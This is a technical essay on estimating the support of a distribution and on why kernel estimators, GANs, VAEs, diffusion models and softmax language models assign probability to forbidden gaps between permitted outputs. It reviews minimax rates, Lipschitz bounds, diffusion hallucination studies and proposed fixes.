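Cuevas and Fraiman propose fitting a density and taking the set where it exceeds a threshold that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. They point out that taking the set where the fitted density is merely positive gives the whole space if the kernel is Gaussian, which is useless, and a union of balls again if the kernel has a finite reach. If the threshold shrinks too fast, the estimate includes regions outside the support where the fitted density exceeds the threshold only because of error. If it shrinks too slowly,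 the estimate misses parts of the support where the density is low. How much it misses depends on how abruptly the density ends, which they describe by a number γ, defined so that the volume where the density is positive but below t shrinks as t^γ.

The easy case is a density that stays above some positive level up to the edge of its support, as in the two-interval example. If the support also has a reasonably simple boundary and no ever-sharper spikes, the volume of the error can shrink as fast as n^(−s) for any s below 1/d. Cuevas and Fraiman also measure the error by Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set. Among n uniform points in a unit cube, the largest empty cube has a volume of about (log n)/n. If the balls centered on these points have a radius much smaller than that cube's side, their union leaves a hole, so the Hausdorff error can't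 shrink faster than ((log n)/n)^(1/d).

A developer can estimate how much permitted probability such a union covers without any assumptions about p. The estimate is the share of training points that lie within the chosen radius of another training point. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) studies estimates of this kind, which leave out one observation at a time. The mean squared error is at most 7/n in any number of dimensions, so with a million examples the typical error is at most about a quarter of a percentage point. Permitted examples give no comparable estimate of how much forbidden territory the union covers, because none of them lies there.

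### Why a sample can show that a region is occupied but not that it is empty

One training point inside a region shows that the source produces outputs there. A lack of training points is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a sample of 10,000 nearly always misses a region that holds a millionth of the probability.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, shows that the same asymmetry holds for many features of a density. His best-known example is the number of modes, or separate peaks. A sample can support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a density has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three, because an extra peak might hold too little probability to appear in the data. Donoho gets the lower limit by taking all the distributions close enough to the sample to remain plausible and finding the smallest number of modes among them.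 A slight change to a distribution can add a peak, but it can't remove one that is already clear.

For the two intervals, a large sample can therefore show that p has at least two modes with a valley between them, but not that the density falls to zero there. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the valley's probability, provided the region was chosen before looking at the data. If none of 10,000 training points falls in B, p(B) is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

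If we assume the density is smooth, this also limits the density itself. If p has Lipschitz constant L and equals a at some point, at least a²/L of its probability lies within a/L of that point. If that neighbourhood is inside B, a²/L is at most 3/n, so a is at most √(3L/n). With L = 2 and 10,000 points, the limit is about 0.024, compared with a density of 0.5 on the intervals. The limit shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero, and L has to come from outside the data. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* similarly concludes from Donoho's work that there are usually no useful confidence bands for an unknown curve without a restriction on its smoothness or shape.

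Donoho's impossibility result applies only when a test must reach a stated confidence at a stated sample size. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) instead consider tests that make a new guess after each observation and may be wrong only finitely many times. Such tests can separate densities with a single peak from all others. But a developer using one would never know whether it had already made its last mistake, so it gives no basis for approving a model trained on a fixed dataset.

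### A bandwidth that shrinks near the edge

A single bandwidth for the whole space is a poor choice for finding the support. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Adaptation to Lowest Density Regions with Application to Support Recovery*, start from the fact that a kernel estimate is less noisy where the density is low. Its variance at a point t is about p(t)/(n·h^d), but the textbook calculation replaces p(t) with the highest value the density could have. Keeping p(t), and balancing the variance against a bias of order h^β, gives a bandwidth of order

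h(t) = (p(t)/n)^(1/(2β+d)),

which shrinks as the density falls. The error is then of order (p(t)/n)^(β/(2β+d)), which is smaller than the textbook n^(−β/(2β+d)) wherever p(t) is small. So the estimate has a smaller absolute error in places with fewer observations (though not a smaller error relative to p(t), which is tiny there).

This works until the density falls to about n^(−β/(β+d)), where a window of the recommended width contains about one training point. Below that density, no estimator beats one that always outputs zero by more than a constant factor. The error of always outputting zero is p(t). For a million points in one dimension with β = 2, ignoring constants, the textbook error is about 0.004 and the crossover density is 0.0001.

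In practice p(t) is unknown, so the method estimates the variance from the training points near t. This estimate is erratic in narrow windows, so Patschkowski and Rohde give it a minimum value. They compute the density estimate for a grid of bandwidths and discard any bandwidth whose estimate differs from those of narrower windows by more than noise would explain. From the rest, they choose the one with the lowest estimated variance. Down to the crossover, the resulting error is within a factor of order (log n)^(3/2) of the best possible, and the method doesn't require the value of β in advance, as long as β is at most 2. The resulting function may not integrate to 1, so anyone sampling from it must rescale it first.

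Older methods with variable bandwidths do the opposite. *Central limit theorem for the variable bandwidth kernel density estimators* (2017) traces one family of them back to Abramson. In this family, the bandwidth at each training point is h divided by a function of the density there. Abramson used the square root of the density, so isolated points get wide bumps. This gives smoother tails, but a stray training point at the edge of a gap would spread its probability further into the gap than any other point.

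The method of Patschkowski and Rohde doesn't reach the best possible error below the crossover, and they prove that no method can if β is unknown. They illustrate the difficulty with the triangular density 1 − |x| on [−1,1]. Each of the two stretches where this density is below n^(−1/2) holds, on average, less than one of the n training points. A statistician who knows that β = 1 can safely round such low estimates down to zero, but one who doesn't know β can't tell whether to do that or to average over a wider window. Any estimator that achieves the improved rate at low densities in a smoother class will, for some rougher density, make an error of order n^(−β/(β+d)) at a point where the true density is far smaller than that, where β is the smoothness of the rougher class. So a rule for treating low estimates as zero depends on a value of β that the data don't supply.

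For the support itself, Patschkowski and Rohde prove that the volume of the error can't in general shrink faster than

n^(−γβ/(β+d)),

where γ again describes how abruptly the density ends. Thresholding their density estimate at about n^(−β/(β+d)) achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, for β up to 2. The product γβ can't exceed 1. When it equals 1 the rate becomes n^(−1/(β+d)), which is slower for smoother densities. With a million points in one dimension the error is of order 0.001 if β = 1 and 0.01 if β = 2. A smoother density is easier to estimate at a typical point, but its edge is harder to find because so few outputs fall near it.

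Finding the set where the density exceeds a fixed positive level is harder than finding the support. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (Rigollet and Vert, 2009) proves that the best rate for such a level set is (n/log n)^(−γβ/(2β+d)), where γ now describes how quickly the density crosses the level. With a million points, one dimension and β = γ = 1, this rate is of order 0.01, ignoring the logarithm, against 0.001 for the support. The level set is harder to find because background probability makes small bumps difficult to detect. If a region ought to be empty, an unexpected bump holding a thousandth of the probability shows up within a few thousand draws. If the region already holds a tenth of the probability, the same bump only raises its share from 10% to 10.1%, which takes 100,000 draws or more to detect.

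The two tasks also need different bandwidths. A bandwidth of order n^(−1/(2β+d)) suits both the density as a whole and its level sets. But Patschkowski and Rohde show that for supports it gives a slower convergence rate than necessary, whatever the threshold. They add that a density estimator's average accuracy is not an adequate guide to how well it recovers the support. A developer who tunes the bandwidth for overall fit may therefore choose the wrong one for the edges of the support, where the forbidden region begins.

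### Many dimensions

In d dimensions, the variance of a kernel estimate is of order 1/(n·h^d), because a window of width h covers only a fraction h^d of the space. The best bandwidth is then proportional to n^(−1/(2β+d)) and the error to n^(−β/(2β+d)), the standard rate that *Minimax spectral estimation of weighted Laplace operators* (2025) also derives for wavelet-based estimators. With 100 dimensions, β = 2 and a billion training points, the bandwidth factor n^(−1/104) is still about 0.82, and the error factor is 0.67. Halving the bandwidth would take 2¹⁰⁴ (about 2 × 10³¹) times as much data.

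In any number of dimensions, a model can leave the gap empty, with q(B) = 0, if its kernel's reach is shorter than the distance from the training data to B. The difficulty is generalizing as well. Suppose each output in the two-interval example has 99 further coordinates, all uniform on [0,1], and only the first coordinate determines whether the output is forbidden. A box-shaped kernel that extends 0.25 in every direction keeps B empty. But even with a billion training points, the chance that a new permitted output gets any density is at most 4 × 10⁻²², so the model does little more than reproduce its training examples with small changes. If the kernel extends 0.82 in every direction, the model covers the permitted region, but almost 10% of its probability falls in B.

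Someone who knew that only the first coordinate mattered could avoid this choice by using a narrow bandwidth for that coordinate and wide ones for the rest, which would make the problem one-dimensional again. The wide bandwidths would push some outputs outside [0,1] in the other coordinates, but this is harmless if those outputs are permitted. *Confidence Bands for the Gradient Lines of a Density Function* (2026) attributes the curse of dimensionality to estimating a density from smoothness assumptions alone. Better assumptions about structure can remove the curse, but somebody has to justify them for the data at hand.

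Without such assumptions, the cost applies to every method of estimating a support. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues prove this for sets without thin spikes, from which samples arrive with a density above some minimum. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set. Leaving out a factor for the motion of the system they study, an estimator that is to come within a distance r of the right set, with probability 1 − δ, needs at least

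(R/r)^d · log(1/(2δ)) / 2^(d+1)

samples for some sets in the class. For an accuracy of a tenth of the radius with 95% confidence, that is about 11 million samples in 10 dimensions, 10¹⁴ in 20 and 10⁷⁰ in 100. The proof covers only samples drawn independently. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, the researchers also chose their samples adaptively to seek out the edges of the set. That improved the results by a constant factor, but the number of samples still grew steeply with the dimension.

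They also warn against using the share of probability covered as a substitute for distance. An estimate can cover 99.99% of the probability and still miss a small, remote piece of the set. A density model can therefore have high measured coverage while completely omitting a permitted but unusual kind of output that is far from everything else.

### Whether low intrinsic dimension helps

Real data rarely vary freely in all their dimensions. A photograph of a face has millions of pixel values, but most settings of those values don't look like a face, and the ones that do might vary in only a few dozen independent ways. If the data lie on or near a k-dimensional surface, k can replace d in some of these rates. *Estimation of Conformal Metrics* (2026) gives one such rate, assuming that every small ball of radius r centred on a point of the support holds at least a fixed multiple of r^k of the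 probability. The expected Hausdorff distance between n training points and the support is then at most a constant times ((log n)/n)^(1/k), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space.

The table shows how much this helps with a billion training points. It leaves out the constants, so the entries are only rough sizes relative to the width of the data.

| Dimension | Bandwidth factor for β = 2 | Farthest a permitted output lies from the data |
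|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.00000002 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.00014 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

If the permitted data vary in five ways, a billion examples leave no large holes, and short-range bumps can cover the permitted region without reaching across a moderately wide gap. If the data vary in 20 ways, a billion examples leave holes about 40% as wide as the full range of the data, so a forbidden gap narrower than that looks much like a hole left by chance.

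A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't make an ordinary kernel suitable, because the bumps spread in all d directions, including those that lead off the surface. If a Gaussian bump has standard deviation h in each of 100 coordinates, a typical sample lies about 10h from the training point. With h = 0.04, which was ample for the two intervals in one dimension, that distance is about 0.4. If the surface has only five dimensions, almost all of that displacement is off the surface. If outputs are permitted within some tolerance of the surface, h has to be about ten times smaller than the tolerance, and the bumps may then be too short to cover the surface between training points. A better kernel would be long along the surface and thin across it, but it would have to follow the surface as it bends, and the developer would have to estimate the surface's directions from the same limited data.

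The shape of the region where the data lie can slow estimation as much as its dimension does. *A minimax theory for pointwise density estimation on geometrically complex domains* (2026) constructs a family of domains on which the best possible error for the density at a point shrinks only as (log n)^(−s), where s measures smoothness. For s = 1 and a billion examples, that factor is about 0.048, and halving it would take a billion billion examples. On another domain, which is connected and shaped like a ladder, the best rate oscillates as the sample grows instead of following a steady power of n. A developer who extrapolated from the improvement between a million and ten million examples on such a domain could be misled, since the next tenfold increase might bring much less.

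## Training neural generators on separated data

A kernel estimator's formula gives the probability it assigns to the forbidden region, but nobody can integrate a large neural network's density over a whole region. For one family of generators, however, the network's Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the probability of the gap.

### Why a continuous generator has to cross the gap

These generators draw a vector of Gaussian noise and turn it into an output in one pass through a network. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train the generator against a second network, which learns to distinguish its outputs from real data. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress data into a noise-like code and to reconstruct the data from it. Most normalizing flows also work this way. Their networks are invertible, so a developer can compute the density of any output.

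The output changes continuously with the noise, so it must pass through B to get from one interval to the other. The noise vectors that map into B have positive probability, so q(B) is greater than zero.

In more than one dimension, the outputs must still include a path from one piece to the other, but that path can avoid a particular forbidden region. If B is a disc between two clusters in a plane, the path can bend around it through permitted space, but if everything outside the clusters is forbidden, the path must cross forbidden space. Flows are more constrained than GANs because an invertible continuous map can't cut or puncture the space. A GAN can map its noise onto a ring and leave the middle empty, but a flow that starts from Gaussian noise can't.

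The crossing may use up very little of the noise. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove how little. Let D be the distance between the two pieces and L the generator's Lipschitz constant, and suppose half of the generator's probability lands on one piece. Take all the noise vectors that land there, and widen that set by D/L in every direction. Each added vector gives an output less than D away from the piece, so it can't have reached the other piece and must land in the gap. The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions gives the least probability that such a widening can add. A set with probability 1/2 grows to at least Φ(D/L), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The gap therefore receives at least

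Φ(D/L) − 1/2.

At D/L = 0.1 this is 4%. For small D/L it is close to 0.4·D/L, so getting it below 10⁻⁶ requires an L of about 400,000·D, and getting it below 10⁻¹² requires about 4 × 10¹¹·D. In the two-interval example, B is half as wide as the gap, so half that L is enough. A generator that matches the data there has a slope of at most 0.8 over nearly all of its noise, but for a forbidden mass of 10⁻¹² it would also need a slope of 2 × 10¹¹ over a stretch of noise 2.5 × 10⁻¹² wide.

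The bound is the same for any number of noise or output dimensions, but it depends on how the probability is divided between the pieces. If one piece holds 99% of the probability, the minimum falls to about 0.027·D/L, a fifteenth of its value for an even split, because the generator can place its jump in the tail of the noise distribution. Gaps between two large groups of outputs are therefore the hardest to empty.

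### What GANs and VAEs do in practice

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 draws from an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −m and m. With m = 10, the VAE reproduced both curves but put many samples between them. The GAN put few samples there but missed parts of the curves. The researchers also measured how steep each network was, and compared the share of its samples between −m/2 and m/2 with the minimum the theorem allows at that steepness. For both models, the share fell to about that minimum. Training seems to lower the probability of the gap until the network's steepness prevents any further reduction.

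Matching this mixture exactly would require a Lipschitz constant of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The trained networks had far smaller constants, and larger networks or longer training would not have made up the difference. The VAE's constant grew only in proportion to the number of layers and roughly with the logarithm of the training time.

Steep GANs are also hard to train, so developers often limit the steepness. Spectral normalization, a common way to do this, kept the generator's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below in this experiment, and the GAN produced only one of the two curves. When the researchers raised the target to about 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both curves but also became more likely to lose parts of the distribution. Dropping one curve keeps the gap nearly empty, but it also removes half the permitted outputs.

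One of three common remedies is to train several generators and choose one at random for each output. Because the choice is discrete, the generators don't have to produce outputs in the gaps between pieces of the data. But the developer needs at least as many generators as there are pieces, and has to get each generator to stay on its own piece.

Another remedy is to reject samples where the generator's Jacobian (the matrix of its slopes) is large, since those probably come from the jump. In one dimension, the density of an output is the density of its noise divided by the slope, so this amounts to discarding outputs with low density. The rule works well when the slope is 10¹¹ in the gap and below 1 elsewhere, but it works badly when some permitted outputs are rare, because the generator has to be steep around those too.

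The third remedy is to add more randomness inside the network, which Salmona and colleagues describe as a proposal for flows. If the added noise is Gaussian and the output varies continuously with it, the theorem still applies, because it holds for any number of noise dimensions. The extra noise can then help only by making the whole map steeper.

### Many small steps

A diffusion model applies its network many times. Salmona and colleagues found that a diffusion model put fewer samples between the same two curves than the GAN did, although the diffusion model's network was much less steep. They concluded that diffusion models don't suffer from the limitation.

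The theorem still applies to the whole sampling run, since the final output is a continuous function of the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds. But the run can become steep more easily. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by 2.7%, the whole run stretches them by a factor of almost 4 × 10¹¹, which is about what a gap probability of 10⁻¹² requires at D = 1. So the need for steepness no longer rules out a nearly empty gap, but the model still has to learn to stretch in the right places.

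Aithal and colleagues trained a model on data from three bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model did not learn the gaps between the curves well enough and generated some samples there. Under the true distribution, the chance of a value more than six standard deviations from its centre is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so 100 million draws would contain such a value only about one time in five. The samples in the gaps were therefore errors of the model.

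Near the end of sampling, the exact score climbs from about −189 to +189 between 1.49 and 1.51, with a slope of nearly 40,000 at the midpoint. The network smoothed this jump into a gradual rise. When the researchers ran the same sampler with the exact score, they found no samples between the curves.

They also moved the third curve from 3 to 4, and far fewer samples fell in the wider gap than in the narrower one. Using more sampling steps also reduced the number of samples in the gaps. In two dimensions, they trained a model on 100,000 points from 25 bell curves arranged in a square grid. The misplaced samples lay between adjacent curves in the same row or column, and almost none lay between diagonal neighbours.

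Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 small synthetic images that could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each in its own column and each at most once. About 5% of the model's images contained the same shape twice. An image with two squares is not the average of two training images, so the model can't have been interpolating pixel by pixel. The researchers plotted the network's internal representations and found the two-square images between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom. The plotting method, t-SNE, can distort distances, so this is only suggestive. If the plot is accurate, a forbidden output can lie in a gap in the network's representation even when it is far from all the data in pixel space. A model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands likewise produced otherwise sharp images of hands with six to eight fingers.

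### Whether smoothing has to fill the gap

The same smoothing lets a diffusion model produce new outputs, and Chen's analysis of two training points shows why training doesn't remove it. The training loss averages the score's error over noisy copies of the training points. When the noise is low, almost none of these copies lie in the middle of the gap between the points, so an error there adds almost nothing to the loss. A penalty on roughness then pushes the learned score towards a straight line across the gap.

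At noise variance t, Chen's smoothed score matches the exact score up to a distance of κ√t from each of the two training points, on the side facing the other point, and is a straight line in between. A larger κ means the network fits more closely. If the smoothing starts at a low noise level, Chen's formulas imply that the share of outputs strictly between the two points is about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds κ. For κ = 2, that share is 2.3% and the loss is about 0.006, on a scale where a score of zero everywhere has a loss of 1. To reduce the share to 10⁻¹², κ must be about 7 and the loss about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, an error too small for any training run to detect reliably.

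In this idealised model, the share doesn't depend on how far apart the two points are. But Aithal and colleagues found fewer samples in wider gaps, so real networks don't follow the model exactly.

In a space of many dimensions, smoothing changes the score only along the line through the two training points. Along that line, the points pull a noisy sample in opposite directions. Perpendicular to it, both pull the sample straight back with the same strength, so the exact score is already linear in those directions, and averaging a linear function over a symmetric window doesn't change it. The sampler therefore produces new points on the line and none beside it. Chen reports a similar effect in experiments with data on simple curved surfaces. Unlike an ordinary kernel, a model can thus generalize along the surface where the data lie without spreading into the space around it.

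This doesn't help if the gap is in the surface, as it is for the two intervals, where the result depends on how far the smoothing reaches. Suppose we average the exact score over a distance of 0.01 on either side, with 10,000 training points. Neighbouring points are much closer together than that, so their pulls nearly cancel, and samples that stay between them fill the holes between permitted points. In the wide gap, the averaging changes the score only within 0.01 of the midpoint, and the score still points outward there. As the noise falls, that push grows without limit and drives samples out to the data. If the smoothing starts late in the process, the forbidden mass ends up far below 10⁻¹². The smoothing also slightly thins the outputs at the ends of the intervals.

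So smoothing can fill the holes left by chance and still leave the gap nearly empty, if its reach is longer than the spacing of the data and much shorter than the gap. A kernel's bandwidth must meet the same condition, but a developer sets the bandwidth directly, while the reach of a network's smoothing results from its architecture and training. In Chen's model, the reach grows with the gap, because a straight line across the gap is the smoothest choice however wide the gap is.

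In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) control the reach of the smoothing more directly. They write the exact score for a finite training set as a weighted average of pulls toward the training points. Late in sampling, the nearest point has nearly all the weight, so the sampler copies it. To reduce copying, they add a temperature that spreads the weight over several nearby points, and they raise it as the noise falls. They warn that if the temperature is too high, distant training points also contribute and the output leaves the region of realistic images. The right temperature depends on the width of the narrowest gap that matters, which the training points alone don't determine.

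### How steep the score must be

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, try to turn the link between smooth scores and filled gaps into a formula. For a point x at distance δ from the data, they prove that the model's density satisfies

p(x) ≥ C·exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2).

Here C is the model's lowest density on the data's support, S is the largest magnitude of the score near the data, and L is now the Lipschitz constant of the score rather than of the generator. The proof follows the log density along the straight line from the nearest data point to x. The paper calls L the main factor in how much probability falls outside the support, and concludes that a low L forces the model to put probability in the gaps.

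The formula gives little support for that conclusion. The score is the rate at which the log density changes, and it never exceeds S on the way to x, so the log density can fall by at most Sδ. This already gives the lower bound C·exp(−Sδ), and the term with L only weakens it. For the bell curves at 1 and 2 with standard deviation 0.05, the density at the midpoint is about 4 × 10⁻²² of the density at a peak. With S = 193 and δ = 0.5, the bound without L gives a ratio of about 10⁻⁴². With L = 39,600 included, it gives about 10⁻²¹⁹². Both bounds hold, but the full formula is far too loose to show what L does.

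A more careful argument supports the researchers' intuition. If a gap has width 1 and the density at its middle is 10⁻¹² times the density at its edges, the log density must fall by 27.6 over a distance of 0.5, so the score must average at least 55 in size over that distance. If the data are flat up to the edge, the score is zero at the edge and again at the midpoint, where the density is lowest. For the score to rise from zero, average 55 and return to zero within a distance of 0.5, L must be at least 442. With L capped at 100, the density at the midpoint is at least 0.2% of the density at the edge. A low L therefore forces probability into the gap, but a high L doesn't keep it out, because the score could be steep outside the gap instead.

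Their experiments support this. On three bell curves centred at 1, 1.5 and 2, a stronger penalty on the network's weights or a smaller training set made the score smoother and put more samples between the curves. (The paper gives the standard deviation as 0.035 in two places and 0.35 in another, but it must be 0.035, because curves ten times wider would overlap and leave no gap.) Both changes also make the score less accurate in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate smoothness as the cause. On photographs of hands, the error in the score accounted for a little under half of the variation in the number of malformed hands (R² = 0.44).

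### Trajectories that get stuck

The choice of sampler also matters, even with the same trained network. The original sampler, DDPM, adds a little new noise at each step. A popular faster one, DDIM, adds none and usually skips most of the steps. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a grid of 25 bell curves, with 100,000 samples each. DDIM put 7.8% of its samples between the curves, and DDPM put 0.5% there. DDIM remained worse when it took many more steps, so skipping steps doesn't explain the difference.

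Their explanation begins with the exact score for a mixture of bell curves. Late in the process, a sample moves quickly toward the line segment between the two nearest centres, then slides along it toward one of them. At the midpoint, the pulls toward the two centres balance. This balance is unstable, but under DDIM a sample that comes close enough to the midpoint moves away so slowly that the process ends while it is still in the gap. Under DDPM, random noise pushes the sample off the midpoint, and the score then pulls it away twice as strongly as in DDIM.

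Ashiq and colleagues write in an appendix that the rate is zero for both samplers under the exact score. The slow region around the midpoint exists, but almost no trajectory enters it. This resolves the paper's apparent conflict with the theory of diffusion models, according to which both samplers reproduce the target distribution when the score is exact and the steps are small. It also resolves the apparent conflict with the finding of Aithal and colleagues that the exact score produced no samples between the curves.

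In one dimension, the trajectories of a deterministic sampler never cross, so those that end between two curves all start in one narrow interval of the noise. That interval has the same probability under the noise distribution as the gap has under the target distribution. For the curves at 1 and 2 in the three-curve example, less than one starting point in a billion leads to a final value between 1.3 and 1.7.

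An imperfect score sends far more trajectories into the gaps. On the grid, the researchers counted how many entered the middle 70% of a segment during the last part of the run.

| Sampler | Entered the middle region | Ended between curves, if they entered | Ended between curves, if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 9.9% | 73.5% | 0.6% |
| DDPM | 4.2% | 10.3% | 0.1% |

The two explanations are therefore compatible, since errors in the score bring samples into the middle and the lack of noise keeps them there. The errors can also help trap the samples. Ashiq and colleagues show that if the learned score is smooth enough at the midpoint, the balance there becomes stable and the midpoint attracts nearby samples. DDPM's random noise can still move samples away in that case, but DDIM adds no noise, so they stay.

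Their theory also explains the empty diagonals that Aithal and colleagues saw. The midpoint of a grid square's diagonal is equally far from all four corners, so the two corners on that diagonal can't dominate the score there.

### What the fixes achieve and what they cost

One fix is to detect bad samples as they form. At every step, a diffusion model predicts the finished output. For good samples this prediction settles, but for samples between modes it keeps changing, because the score is steep there. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of the prediction over a chosen range of steps and discarded samples above a threshold. On the bell curves, this removed 95% of the bad samples and kept 98% of the good ones. On the shapes, the figures were 95% and 95%, and on about 130 hand images that the researchers labelled themselves, they were 80% and 81%. If 5% of the shape images are bad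 before filtering, about 0.3% of those that pass are bad.

In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) instead correct the score during sampling. They estimate its second derivative, which is large where the score bends between modes, and subtract a multiple of it to sharpen the bend. Out of 100,000 samples, the number between modes fell from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. On the shapes dataset, repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1% of images, but blank, noisy images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images didn't change, so the correction pushed samples out of the gap without bringing them back to the data. Chandran and colleagues call the correction destructive and think it is unsuitable for tasks such as protein design, where uncertain regions may hold the outputs people want.

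Bhosale and colleagues add a training penalty that is large when the score's slope is small, and they weight it toward the last steps of sampling. Computing the full matrix of slopes requires too much computation for images, so they estimate it from variances that the network learns to predict. The rate of bad samples fell from 52 to 27 in a million in one dimension, but only from 1.18% to 1.08% in two dimensions. The effect on images was often larger (see table).

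| Change | Data | Invalid outputs before | Invalid outputs after | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on changing predictions (Aithal and colleagues) | Shapes | about 5% | about 0.3% | 5% of good images discarded |
| Sharper score in sampling (Chandran and colleagues) | Shapes | 6.0% | 2.1% | four times as many blank images |
| Penalty on a smooth score (Bhosale and colleagues) | Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | new training run |
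| Penalty on a smooth score (Bhosale and colleagues) | Chessboards | 71% | 56% | new training run |
| DDPM instead of DDIM (Ashiq and colleagues) | Grid of 25 curves | 7.8% | 0.5% | 1,000 steps instead of 50 |

The starting rates for the shapes differ because each group trained its own model, and Bhosale and colleagues also count missing or misplaced shapes as errors. The starting rate can vary even within their paper. For hands, the penalty reduces errors from 11.0% to 5.0% in one table and from 23.3% to 5.2% in another, so the improvement is either a little more than twofold or more than fourfold. Each image result comes from 600 samples, so even a result with no errors would leave a forbidden mass of up to 0.5% possible.

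Some fixes reduce errors by giving up variety. Bhosale and colleagues compare three systems on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and recall (the share of real images that the generated ones resemble). A plain diffusion model had a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.41. Dynamic guidance, which steers each step toward a class that it selects along the way, raised precision to 0.75 but lowered recall to 0.23. The penalty proposed by Bhosale and colleagues improved on the plain model in both measures, with a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.51.

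A program can count new permitted chessboards directly by checking whether each position obeys a list of rules and whether it occurs in the training set. Of 190,000 boards from the plain model, 60,842 were both valid and new. Letting the network learn its variances raised this to 69,950, and adding the penalty raised it to 77,421. Errors fell as generalization rose in this experiment, although more than half of the gain in valid new boards came from the learned variances alone.

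More data also reduces errors greatly. The plain model had an error rate of 90% when trained on a quarter of the shapes dataset and 29.5% when trained on all of it. A model's own outputs can serve as extra data only after filtering. Aithal and colleagues retrained a model repeatedly on its unfiltered samples, and the share of repeated shapes grew with each generation. Bhosale and colleagues generated 15,000 images of playing cards per round, kept only those that passed an automatic check, and retrained on the enlarged set. Errors fell from 8.0% to 1.1% in six rounds. But the check is a validity oracle, so the model did not learn the boundary from permitted examples alone.

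The lowest rate any of these fixes reached was 27 in a million, on a one-dimensional problem with three bell curves. Reaching 10⁻¹² would take a further reduction by a factor of 27 million, while the fixes in the table reduce errors by factors of about 1.3 to 20.

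## Language models and the strings they have not seen

For numbers and images, a gap is a stretch of space between clusters of data. Strings of text are separate points, so for a language model a gap is a set of forbidden strings that closely resemble permitted ones or recombine their parts. For some drug, "Take 5 mg twice a day" might be the right advice, while following "Take 50 mg twice a day" might kill the patient. A language model picks discrete tokens one at a time, so it can produce two permitted strings without producing anything in between. But the usual output layer gives every string some probability, so q(B) is never exactly zero.

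### How small softmax can make a probability

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. If the highest and lowest scores differ by R nats and the vocabulary has V tokens, every token has a probability of at least

e^(−R)/V.

For R = 40 and V = 100,000, the minimum probability of a single token is about 4 × 10⁻²³. The minimum for a string of 100 tokens is about 10⁻²²³⁷, so a single string's probability can be positive but negligible.

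There are many forbidden strings, though, and their probabilities add up. Suppose only one token is permitted at some step and the other 99,999 all lead to forbidden strings. Even if each of those tokens has the lowest possible score, their total probability is about V·e^(−R), or 4 × 10⁻¹³. Over 1,000 such steps, the forbidden mass reaches 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 400 times the 10⁻¹² threshold. Widening the range of scores from 40 to a little over 46 nats would bring the forbidden mass below the threshold, while a range of only 20 nats would raise it to about 19%. Softmax therefore can't make the forbidden mass exactly zero, but it can make it negligible if the scores can spread widely enough.

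Trained models are usually far above these minimums. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-2's probabilities for the word after "The" at the start of a document. The token ranked about 4,340th has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the one ranked about 5,230th has 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the roughly 890 tokens between them must hold 2.5% to 3% of the probability. Many tokens at this depth, such as "poet" and "hackers", are good continuations, so a low probability doesn't mean that a token is an error.

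Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain the long tail as hedging. Log loss is infinite if a word occurs that the model ruled out, so training favours a little probability everywhere. They treat the model's next-word distribution as a mixture,

λ·(true distribution) + (1 − λ)·(nearly uniform distribution),

with λ close to 1. A small share of noise at each step adds up over a document. With λ = 0.999, a text of 1,000 words has a 63% chance of containing at least one word drawn from the uniform part.

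One such word can also spoil the words after it. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, the output became nonsense as soon as the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training, because the resulting four-word context had never occurred there either.

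### Output layers that give exact zeros

Softmax can't reach zero because it gives the distribution that maximises the average score plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out that the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so moving a little probability to a token that has none always increases this sum. With a quadratic penalty in place of the entropy, the slope stays finite and the best distribution can contain zeros.

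*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) defines sparsemax as the probability distribution closest to the vector of scores in Euclidean distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.2, the number is 1.25 and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09.

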